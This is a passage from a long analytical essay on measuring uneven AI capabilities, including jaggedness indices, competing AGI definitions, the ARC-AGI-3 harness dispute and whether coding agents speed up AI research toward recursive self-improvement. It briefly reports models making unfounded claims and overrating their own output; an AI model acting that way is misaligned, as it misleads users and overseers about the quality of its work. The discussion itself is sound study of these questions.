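But the index measures how hard a benchmark is for AI models, so Astra's scores don't mean that it is better at mathematics than at programming by human standards. If every model is bad at copying footnotes, a footnote benchmark gets a high difficulty rating. The newest model in the invented table could score 15% on it, as its ECI predicts, and its abilities would still look even. The separate scores can't show which field is improving faster either, because Epoch scales both to rise at the same pace as the general index.

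Small differences in ECI also mean little. Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. A model's score can shift when Epoch adds new data, even if the model has no new results. How much improvement a point represents is also debatable. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 need not be the same improvement as going from 115 to 130.

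Models with similar general scores can differ a lot in practice, as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra did on Epoch's own work. Kan and colleagues found that GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest overall score on their specialist benchmark even though it was bad at software engineering.

### A jaggedness index

To find out whether a model is uneven by human standards, somebody has to give people the same tasks. Morris and colleagues propose converting a model's result on each task to a z-score against a human population:

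z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

They cut off any z-score beyond a chosen limit C, so with C = 3 a score of 5 becomes 3 and a score of −4 becomes −3. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the resulting z-scores:

J = √( (1/N) × Σ(zᵢ − z̄)² )

where N is the number of tasks and z̄ is the average z-score. A model with the same z-score at every task has a J of 0.

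Their worked example uses AIME 2025, a mathematics contest with 15 questions, and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. On average, people answered 6.24 questions correctly on AIME 2025 (standard deviation 3.5) and scored 64.2% on ARC-AGI-1 (standard deviation 22.8 points).

| Model | Mathematics score | z | Puzzle score | z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 1.50 |
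| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, J is half the gap between the z-scores. For Gemini 3 Pro, that is (2.29 − 0.47)/2 = 0.91. Its index is lower than its predecessor's mainly because it is much better at the puzzles.

A J of 0.91 is hard to interpret without knowing what individual people would score. The index treats the human population as perfectly smooth, with a J of 0, but almost no individual would score 0. If the two tests had a correlation of 0.5 among people, about one person in 15 would have a gap as large as Gemini 3 Pro's, and about one in 400 a gap as large as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. On that assumption, Gemini 3 Pro would be unusually uneven for a person, but not outside the human range.

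### What the index depends on

The example mixes two human baselines. The mathematics scores come from contest participants, who are much better at the subject than most people, while the puzzle scores come from a broader group. If both models were compared with ordinary adults, they would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics. Their indices would then be about 2.0 and 1.3, and Gemini 3 Pro would look much less human.

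Tests with a maximum score cause another problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro could gain at most 0.51 standard deviations in mathematics before getting every question right, but 2.59 on the puzzles. Almost any big improvement would therefore have made its successor look smoother. A model with perfect scores on both tests would have a J of 0.47, reflecting only how well people do on each test.

The limit C matters most for the superhuman skills that make AI profiles so odd. If a model has z-scores of 8 and −1, J is 4.5 without a limit. A limit of 3 reduces the 8 to 3 and J to 2. The limit is useful because a single extreme score can otherwise swamp everything else, and a z-score of 8 means little in human terms, since fewer than one person in a quadrillion would reach it on a bell curve. But with the same limit, a model with z-scores of 4 and 20 would get a J of 0, as if it were equally good at both tasks.

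The choice of tasks can change J as much as the choice of model can. A model with z-scores of 2 on a mathematics test and −1 on a puzzle test has a J of 1.5. Adding eight more mathematics tests on which it also scores 2 lowers J to 0.9.

Morris and colleagues discuss three ways to choose tasks more systematically. Psychologists' lists of mental abilities have only ten to twenty main categories, but they could leave out things that AI can do and people can't. Lists of job skills are closer to what users care about, but one European list has about 14,000 entries. Researchers could also look at what people use AI for. That would probably miss some of the worst weaknesses, because people stop giving AI tasks it keeps getting wrong.

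The human baseline can mislead even when everyone takes the same test. If nearly everyone can do a task, the human standard deviation is tiny, so a small shortfall produces a large negative z-score. Suppose office workers copy 98% of footnotes correctly, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. A model that copies 90% correctly would have a z-score of −8. That score may fairly describe how unusual the model is, but it exaggerates how much the mistakes matter.

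### When a user can't tell where the errors are

Even with a perfect measure of how uneven an AI's abilities are, users wouldn't know which of their own requests would go wrong. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) analyses this problem with a simple economic model. The AI gets some tasks right and has to guess at the others from the nearest of these. Its guesses are least reliable on tasks far from any it gets right, and users can't see which tasks those are.

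Suppose the spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres. But a person walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span under their feet is

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

If the bridge is worth using only when that average is below 6 metres, the engineer's average of 5 makes it look safe when it isn't.

Gans values each use of the AI at 1 − E/q, where E is the expected squared error and q is larger when mistakes do less harm or are easier to detect. Not using the AI has a value of 0. The expected error averages one-sixth of a span's length, so with q = 1, a task on a short span of length 2 is worth 1 − 2/6 = 0.67 on average, and a task on a long span of length 8 is worth 1 − 8/6 = −0.33. If 20% of tasks are on short spans and 80% are on long ones, a user who can't tell them apart gets 0.2 × 0.67 − 0.8 × 0.33,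 or about −0.13 per task, and should avoid the AI. With an equally accurate AI, a user who can tell them apart and uses it only on the short spans gets about +0.13 per task.

Easier checking can make up for not knowing where the errors are. If q doubles to 2, the user who can't tell the spans apart gets an average of about +0.43 and should use the AI for everything. This may be part of why people find coding agents so useful, since a programmer with a good test suite doesn't have to predict which changes will be wrong.

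Gans's model also suggests why better AI can keep failing in surprising ways. Doubling the number of pylons shrinks the spans to 1 and 4 metres, which makes errors smaller. But users still spend 80% of their time on the longer spans, and the errors are as unevenly spread as before.

The model is theoretical and doesn't estimate the size of these effects for any real AI system. The difference between 5 and 6.8 metres arises because the engineer counts each span once, whatever its length. A benchmark made of tasks drawn at random from users' real work would already give the long spans their proper weight. Companies may also train their AI systems on known weaknesses instead of adding pylons evenly. Even so, knowing where the errors are would be valuable, as it would have been for the consultants whom GPT-4 misled on the brand problem.

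### Are profiles becoming smoother?

Some of AI's greatest weaknesses have shrunk quickly. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored well below the human average on ARC-AGI-1, but OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark in the same series. Scores on the Remote Labor Index have also risen steeply.

AI's strongest skills have improved at the same time, so whether profiles are becoming smoother depends on how one counts abilities beyond the human range. Suppose a model has z-scores of 2 in mathematics and −1 in office work, and its successor has 8 and 0.5. J rises from 1.5 to 3.75 if scores are uncapped, but falls from 1.5 to 1.25 if they are capped at 3. The capped figure is more useful for judging whether AI still fails at ordinary tasks, and the uncapped figure for judging how far its best skills have pulled away from its others.

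*LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that stronger models have more uneven abilities. The researchers gave 30 versions of 19 models 155 open-ended scientific questions, such as how to detect a new fundamental force. Each model kept proposing ideas until one was incoherent or too similar to an earlier one. Stronger models produced more ideas on average, but the number varied much more from question to question.

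That variation is partly due to a higher average. A model that averages two ideas per question can't fall more than two below its average, whereas one that averages thirty can. If a new model had twice as many ideas as an older one on every question, its range would double, though its relative strengths would be the same. The spread divided by the average would be a fairer measure.

Mathur and colleagues also found uneven results across the sciences. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, did better in condensed matter physics than in nanoscience. But the study didn't include human scores, and a human physicist would probably be far more uneven across physics, biology and neuroscience than any of these models. The models tested are also much older than current ones.

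To answer this question convincingly, researchers would have to give each new generation of models the same set of tasks, including some that people judge, and make them hard enough that nobody gets a perfect score. The same people would also have to attempt every task, because separate human averages for each task can show where a model is above or below people, but not how uneven one person's abilities usually are.

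## Does an uneven profile count as general or superhuman intelligence?

Whether the best AI systems of late 2026 come close to artificial general intelligence (AGI) depends mostly on how the definition of AGI treats a system's worst abilities. Models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra look nearly general under definitions that let strengths make up for weaknesses, but all current systems clearly fall short of definitions that rule out any serious weakness. Some systems are superhuman at particular tasks, but none is close to being superhuman at everything.

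### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People often confuse being superhuman at a task with being human-level in general or superhuman in general. Imagine an AI that attempts 100 kinds of computer work. It beats the best expert on 30, beats most experts on another 30, and does worse than a beginner on the other 40. It is superhuman at 30 tasks but not in general. Whether it is human-level in general depends on whether "in general" means most tasks or nearly all of them.

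A single fair contest can show that a system is superhuman at a task, as OpenAI's win in the 2026 AtCoder algorithm division did under that contest's time limit. Winning more contests cannot show that the system is human-level in general, because that claim also covers the tasks it does worst. A system could be human-level in general without being superhuman at anything, if it performed as well as a median professional at every task.

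Being superhuman in general, often called superintelligence, is a much higher standard. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* gives the definition used by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. On almost every kind of mental work, the AI must lead the best humans by twice as much as those humans lead the median professional. If the median professional scores 50 on a task and the best human scores 80, the AI would need 140. The group has a separate name for an AI that only equals top experts at virtually everything. Fable 5.2 doesn't meet even that lower standard, since it matched or beat one paid professional on only 41.3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

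### Most tasks or nearly all?

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2023) rates how well a system performs separately from how wide a range of tasks it can do. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises the paper's five levels above "no AI" as follows.

| Level | Standard |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better |
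| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

A system can rate highly on a narrow task but poorly in general ability. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the example of AlphaGo, a program for playing the board game Go that counts as "Virtuoso Narrow AI". The general systems of 2024 were only "Emerging AGI". To count as "Competent", they would have had to match the median skilled adult across most tasks.

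Fable 5.2 is probably near the border between Emerging and Competent, but its place depends on which tasks are chosen. GPT-5.2, an older model, matched professionals on GDPval's self-contained assignments, yet Fable 5.2 didn't meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee on any of Epoch's tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the DeepMind framework has no fixed procedure for choosing or revising benchmarks, so two careful people could use it and reach different verdicts.

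OpenAI defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Todd takes this to mean that employers would rather hire an AI than a person for almost any job, a standard that current AI plainly doesn't meet. Much valuable work is physical, and matching a professional wouldn't count as outperforming one.

The strongest evidence in favour concerns single occupations. Testers at Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, used more than 20 billion tokens of GPT-6 Astra before its release and judged it a fully capable AI engineer. It could train models, find faults in its own experiments and manage dozens of other agents, at about $6 an hour per agent. If they are right, Astra can do one well-paid job, but it would have to do most such jobs to meet OpenAI's definition.

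Mollick's standard is lower. It requires an AI to be as good as "most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people can do with a computer, excluding physical work and dealing with other people. Taken literally, the imagined system would meet this standard because it beats most experts on 60 of its 100 tasks, even though a beginner would do better on the other 40. It would not meet the standard of the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, whom Todd quotes, which requires an AI to be at least as good as humans at nearly everything cognitive.

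### A score out of ten domains

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can match the range and quality of a well-educated adult's cognitive abilities. It divides these abilities into ten domains, based on a theory psychologists developed from more than a century of human test results. Each domain counts for 10% of the total score.

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
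|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing and speech | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 dates from 2025 and is far behind current models, so its 57% is a poor guide to what Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra would score. On-the-spot reasoning has certainly improved since then. It is harder to tell whether models have also improved at storing memories, where GPT-5 scored zero. This domain includes remembering a person's correction and applying it later without a reminder.

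OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can now do something like this in Codex, by keeping notes after its context window fills up and searching its earlier work for details missing from the notes. Hendrycks and colleagues might not accept this as memory. They call it a "capability contortion" when a strength covers up a weakness. Their main example is loading huge amounts of text into a context window because a model can't store what it learns. They say this takes a lot of computing power and fails on work that takes weeks.

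*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a newer DeepMind framework, also lists ten abilities, but it would count the notes because it measures what the whole system can do, regardless of how. The paper acknowledges that this makes a model seem more intelligent when somebody improves its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Counting the notes seems right for deciding whether an agent can do a job. Notes can preserve a client's preferences, but it is much less clear that they can preserve a skill that takes months of practice.

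Burnell and colleagues compare each system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They argue that a system below the median on even one ability will probably struggle with some real-world work. Their framework can't settle the question yet because good tests of learning, attention, social understanding and metacognition are scarce.

### How averaging can decide the verdict

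Suppose a system scores 90% in nine domains and zero in the tenth. The ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, is

(9 × 90 + 0) / 10 = 81%

The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, so a single zero makes it 0%. The same system can therefore look almost human or completely incapable, depending on the choice of mean. If the worst score were 10% instead of zero, the arithmetic mean would rise by only one percentage point, but the geometric mean would rise to 72%.

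Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean of ten scores but warn that it can mislead. They say a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, offers an alternative that depends less on the choice of one average. It uses a whole family of averages:

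Mₚ = ( (1/n) × Σ sᵢᵖ )^(1/p)

Here n is the number of domains, sᵢ is the score in each one, and p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, and negative values of p penalize weaknesses even more. Fourati's final score is the average of Mₚ over every p from −1 to 1.

| | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Final score |
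|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

Fourati starts from 58% for GPT-5, one point above the total in the ten-domain table. A zero for memory would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces every zero with a millionth of full marks, which gives the 16% in the middle column. Changing only that value to a billionth would lower GPT-5's geometric mean to about 8%, and changing it to 1% would raise the mean to about 39%.

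Fourati defends the lower final score of 24% by noting that it is much closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles on which two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. The similarity was probably a coincidence, since the puzzles don't test long-term memory and GPT-6 Astra has since scored 95.0% on them.

A more basic difficulty is that a score of zero matters much more in some domains than in others. A deaf person with full marks in the other nine domains would have an arithmetic mean of 90% and a geometric mean of zero, but nobody would conclude that deaf people lack general intelligence. Averaging scores can't determine which abilities are essential. It would be more sensible to consider the case for each ability separately and set a minimum score only for those shown to be essential.

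### Learning a game without instructions

François Chollet, an AI researcher, objects to adding up skills at all. As Krakauer summarises his 2019 argument, benchmarks measure skill, and developers can produce skill with enough training data. Chollet proposes measuring how efficiently a system learns something new instead. In line with this, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

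Its newest benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games on a two-dimensional grid. Nobody tells the player the rules, the controls or the goal, so the player has to experiment. The technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), measures efficiency by the number of actions a player needs on first meeting a game. For each level, the credit is roughly

(human actions / AI actions)²

according to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026). If people need 20 actions and the AI needs 40, it gets 25% of the credit.

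ARC Prize set the human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle skill. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. That median is harder to match than it sounds because it excludes everyone who failed.

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9%.

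### The dispute over the harness

The argument began before Astra came out. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objected that the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it lost the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long histories, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

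ARC Prize then tested Astra both ways on games it doesn't publish. Its standard harness makes the model decide which notes to carry forward. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own method of keeping the model's reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for different amounts of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
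|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats this gap as a reason to distrust the 99.9%, which seems too harsh. A person playing the games remembers what they were thinking a minute ago, and OpenAI says the two settings weren't designed for this benchmark. The higher score is therefore a reasonable measure of the system that customers use.

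Astra did almost equally well at every effort level when its reasoning was kept. Without that reasoning, it still had all the information it needed to solve each game but often failed, presumably because it hadn't written down what it would need later. That weakness could matter a great deal in a job that lasts for months. Even so, the lower score of 62.7% may be better than most people would manage. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, though the two sets of games may differ in difficulty.

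Other models may depend on the harness just as much. Another harness, Strands Agents, raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%, according to its makers. They have a product to promote, so their result deserves less weight than ARC Prize's own tests.

At its maximum effort setting, with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI to need more trial and error than people even when it eventually solved a game. ARC Prize calls the result a "step-function change" and says that Astra has met the benchmark's standard, but it is "not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life, and ARC Prize had said at the launch that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove AGI.

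Counting actions also leaves out the money spent. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, enough to pay human testers for nearly 1,500 attempts at a game. It also leaves out whatever Astra learned from similar games during training, although people bring years of experience to a new game too.

### The case that AGI has arrived

OpenAI has not formally declared that Astra is AGI, but in a briefing before the launch its president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here* (Horne, 2026) reports that Brockman personally thinks "we're there".

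The best argument for this view is the range of what one model can do. Astra scored 97.6% on extremely hard mathematics problems, broke into hardened browsers and learned unfamiliar games in fewer actions than people. A narrow system like AlphaGo could only play Go. But OpenAI's launch results also include 41.4% on AutomationBench and 40.9% on its internal data science tasks. Those results include no human baseline, so they don't show whether Astra is below human level on these tasks. Its score of about 21% on the Remote Labor Index is easier to interpret, because the standard there is a professional's work.

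Four researchers made a more careful argument in a commentary in *Nature* in February 2026. They were Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, all then at the University of California San Diego. Johnson, writing for the university, explains that they start from what we expect of people. No human knows everything or can do every cognitive task, so AGI shouldn't have to either. They then set out three tiers of evidence:

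- Turing-test level: basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- Expert level: olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning.
- Superhuman level: revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They argued that language models had already reached the first two tiers, and that few humans reach the third. They said that if we credit individual people with general intelligence on weaker evidence, we must also credit the models to be consistent. Since February, AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics, which strengthens their case.

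Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a reply in the same journal, denies that people and models are comparable. Nobody fully understands how human minds produce behaviour, whereas engineers know that a language model works by predicting text. Vannacci thinks this explains the model's behaviour without any need to credit it with intelligence. But knowing that a model predicts text doesn't explain how it found a particular proof, just as knowing that neurons fire doesn't explain how a mathematician found one. The argument also seems to imply that people would stop being intelligent if neuroscientists completely explained the brain.

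The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a better objection in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* A table listing a good answer to every possible question would pass any written test, but nobody would call it intelligent. Good behaviour therefore doesn't guarantee intelligence, and it is reasonable to ask how a system produces its answers. The logic is correct, but a stored table is a weak explanation of current models, because nobody could have stored the solution to a problem that no one had solved.

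Another commenter, Daniel Story, finds a gap between the commentary's definition and its argument, which matters more for uneven systems. The commentary defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but then dismisses some missing abilities, such as physical control, as irrelevant to intelligence. Its three tiers are lists of achievements, and a system can reach a high tier while failing at ordinary work. These achievements are good evidence that a model has impressive and varied abilities, but they don't show that it can do almost everything a person can.

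### Mollick's trials of Fable 5.2

Mollick takes a position between these camps, calling Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI". He bases this on how it handled hard requests in unrelated fields.

In one trial, Mollick asked the model to turn a small USB keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console. He knew of no public instructions. The model read the code of the two apps that controlled the keyboard and worked out how to set the lights and read the knob and joystick. It wrote six games, and they worked on the first try.

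Mollick also asked Fable for a business that would make at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable screened 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sellers which park and water projects local governments were planning. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed to get this from a team of MBA students. But he stopped the experiment before the launch, so it tested Fable's ability to plan a business but not to run one. Fable estimated a 20–40% chance of success.

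Fable's remaining weakness is clearest in its attempt to recreate a notoriously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable covered all 35 major works on the reading list, and Mollick found no major errors. However, the first version was accurate but dull, and the second was a childish game about ringing bells. Fable also gave confident explanations of the poems' rhythm that didn't take into account what Auden had written about them. It didn't detect any of these problems itself.

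These trials show impressive breadth and are more varied than most benchmarks. But Mollick chose them and didn't give the same requests to human experts, so they can't show that Fable beats most experts at most tasks. Mollick also isn't sure whether the website was dull because of the model's poor taste or because of the instructions, which a human designer might have got wrong too.

### People are uneven too

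The obvious defence of an uneven AI is that nobody expects a brilliant mathematician to be good at managing staff. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) develops this defence, citing evidence that human expertise is brittle and rarely carries over from one field to another. It argues that if people are mostly collections of narrow skills and still count as generally intelligent, an "archipelago of experts" made of millions of specialised modules should count too.

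*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) goes further and denies that humans are general. It argues that we can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, and that we seem general to ourselves because we don't notice the problems we can't handle. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, and Elon Musk say the brain is general because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. The paper replies that real people never have enough of any of these.

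This defence works well against the demand that AGI be perfect or able to do everything, but less well against a demand for minimum competence. The mathematician who can't manage staff can still copy footnotes, book a dentist's appointment and follow a conversation in a noisy room. People's worst abilities are seldom far below what nearly everyone else can do, whereas an AI that can prove a theorem can still fail at a routine office task. Morris and colleagues, in their paper on jaggedness, therefore suggest thinking of generality as a "floor" that an AI's abilities stay above.

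People can also learn on the job. An editor who gives a new employee forty comments on a first article expects to give fewer on the second. The *Nature* commentary argues that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a single year. That is true once both have finished learning, but most jobs keep requiring new skills, and an employer can't wait ten years for each one. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are good evidence that a model can learn quickly within a single game, but they don't show that it can keep improving at a job for a year. They do count against the idea that it is only an archipelago of experts, since no module could have practised those exact games.

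Finally, people often know when they are out of their depth. A commenter on Daily Nous observes that a philosophy professor can usually say which questions they are likely to get wrong. Epoch AI found that the newest models preferred their own output to better human work, which suggests that they still judge themselves badly. Newer models do seem to make fewer unfounded claims. On an internal test of this, OpenAI reports a rate of 4.2% for Astra, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. People can misjudge themselves too. The programmers in METR's first trial thought that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Perfect self-knowledge would therefore be an unfair requirement, but an agent that works unsupervised needs to recognise when to stop and ask.

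### Are the missing abilities essential?

Todd gives the best reason for reserving the term AGI for systems without important gaps. An AI with such gaps remains a tool that makes people more productive. One that can do almost everything a person can would be more like a huge addition to the workforce, and could speed up science and economic growth far more. On this view, calling today's systems AGI is misleading because it suggests that the big changes have already happened.

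That is a good argument for using the word carefully, but the list of missing abilities keeps getting shorter. Todd noted that the models of early 2026 couldn't beat children at Pokémon. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had finished *Pokémon FireRed*. Todd also listed simple web navigation, projects lasting more than a couple of days, and learning from more than about a week of experience as missing abilities. Agents have since become much better at using computers, and some now finish software tasks that take a person a week. There is the least evidence of progress on learning from longer experience.

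*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) distinguishes abilities that developers could add with current methods from structural gaps that those methods can't close. Playing Pokémon and navigating the web evidently belonged to the first group. Long-term learning may belong to the second if it requires a model to keep changing after its training ends, but better note-taking might be enough for most jobs.

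A few writers think that AGI is impossible. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that producing it would require modelling systems that mathematics can't adequately model, and that recent audits of benchmarks undermine the evidence of progress. The audits cast serious doubt on some scores, including those on SWE-bench Verified, but not on computer-checked proofs or contests with new problems. The impossibility argument also depends on the premise that a machine can match people's abilities only if somebody first models the human mind. AI companies have already matched many of those abilities by training models on data and rewards, without a mathematical theory of the mind.

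## Can superhuman coding produce superhuman ability elsewhere?

Superhuman coding could produce superhuman ability elsewhere if coding agents speed up AI research and the resulting models are also better at other kinds of work. By November 2026 there was fairly good evidence that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Researchers disagree about how much of that speed-up came from AI. It is also unclear how far the speed-up extends to judgment, because the measurements mostly cover tasks with clear answers.

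### The feedback argument

The argument has four steps:

1. AI research consists largely of software work, such as writing code for experiments.
2. Coding agents do that work faster than people.
3. Faster research produces better models sooner.
4. Better models can take over the parts of research that today's models do badly, until they no longer need people.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the end point recursive self-improvement, where an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic writes that it has not reached this point and that doing so isn't inevitable. Such a system could work on its successor's remaining weaknesses, including ones unrelated to software.

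Critics reject different steps in the argument that superhuman coding will speed up AI research and so produce superhuman ability elsewhere. Some doubt that much of AI research is the kind of software work that agents excel at. Others doubt that agents save much time once a person has reviewed and repaired their code. Others expect a shortage of computing power to limit research, because writing an experiment's code faster doesn't make the experiment run faster. They argue that if engineers' time were the main constraint, companies could have hired more engineers. A critic could also accept that AI research will speed up but doubt that this will give models good judgment, which has improved more slowly than their coding.

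### What AI research consists of

Economists often study automation with O\*NET, a US database that breaks about 1,000 jobs into tasks. Its task descriptions are too vague to help much here. The entry closest to an AI researcher's job includes the task "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything the researcher does.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the research and development (R&D) of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks, grouped into six categories that follow the research cycle. One category covers monitoring training runs, maintaining large computer clusters and keeping the service that customers use reliable. Epoch rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task with little or no human involvement. At level 3, AI does large pieces of the task, but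 a person makes the decisions and puts the pieces together.

These ratings are subjective and measure how much AI does, not how easily someone can check its work. Greenblatt discusses checking in the Redwood Research essay on large software tasks. The table sorts examples from both sources by how someone could check the result.

| Task | Checking the result |
|---|---|
| Write a faster version of an experiment from a precise specification | Cheap: compare it with a slow version known to be correct |
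| Build a well-specified internal tool | Cheap: run tests |
| Compare prompts or harnesses | Cheap, if a good and inexpensive benchmark exists |
| Build a practice environment for training a model | Uncertain: a flawed environment can look fine |
| Speed up a full-scale training run | Costly: some changes affect what the model learns, so only large experiments can reveal the harm |
| Decide whether to use a new training recipe at full scale | Costly, and requires judgment |
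| Decide which experiment to run next | Requires judgment: nobody sees what the rejected experiments would have found |

Greenblatt thinks that only a small part of current AI research is easy to check and needs no new ideas. An AI that excelled only at that part would therefore speed up research moderately, until something else held it back. To get more out of expensive experiments than the best human experts do, an AI would need judgment as good as theirs. In early 2026, Greenblatt thought AI was at least several years away from such judgment at the current rate of progress.

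But Greenblatt also thinks that much progress comes from fairly dull research that doesn't depend on brilliant ideas. Very fast engineers with mediocre judgment could contribute a great deal to it if people supplied the ideas. Greenblatt's estimate of the chance that AI R&D will be fully automated by the end of 2028 rose from about 15% to just under 30%, partly because of this possibility and the agents' unexpectedly good results on huge software projects.

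Counting automated tasks can also be misleading. Epoch points out that AIs may not need to write memos for one another, so some tasks could disappear before any AI learns to do them well. Future AI research might look nothing like the research humans do.

### If coding becomes ten times faster

Suppose it takes ten days to test an idea, five to write the code and five to run the experiment. If agents make the coding ten times faster, it takes half a day, and the whole test takes 5.5 days. That is about 1.8 times as fast as before. The general formula, known as Amdahl's law, is

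speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the work that gets faster and s is how many times faster it gets. Even if coding took no time at all, the experiment would still take five days, so the whole process could never be more than twice as fast. If coding were 80% of the work, making it ten times faster would give a speed-up of about 3.6, with an upper limit of 5.

The limit applies only if the rest of the work stays the same, and faster coding can change that work too. Suppose a programmer could halve the experiment's running time by spending another ten days rewriting the code. That would not be worthwhile to save two and a half days, but an agent could do the rewriting in one day. Testing the idea would then take four days, with 1.5 days of coding and 2.5 days of running, which is 2.5 times as fast as the original ten. Researchers could also have agents code small tests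 of ideas, then drop the bad ones before an expensive run. But agents need computing power too, so heavy use of them can leave less for experiments.

Anthropic's output suggests that coding agents have sped up research as well as coding. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, and that engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, modeled what that increase could mean for research. If the code was as good and as concise as before, every model Kwa tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output.

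The discussion of Kwa's note connects this to the ten-day example. If half the work were a strict bottleneck, a team could at most double its useful code, however fast the agents were. An eightfold increase means either the mix of work has changed or much of the extra code is worth little, and both are plausible. Agents often write wordy, duplicated code, and a team that tests more ideas may find good ones no more often than before. Kwa also notes that others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

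### Does weak judgment mean a long wait?

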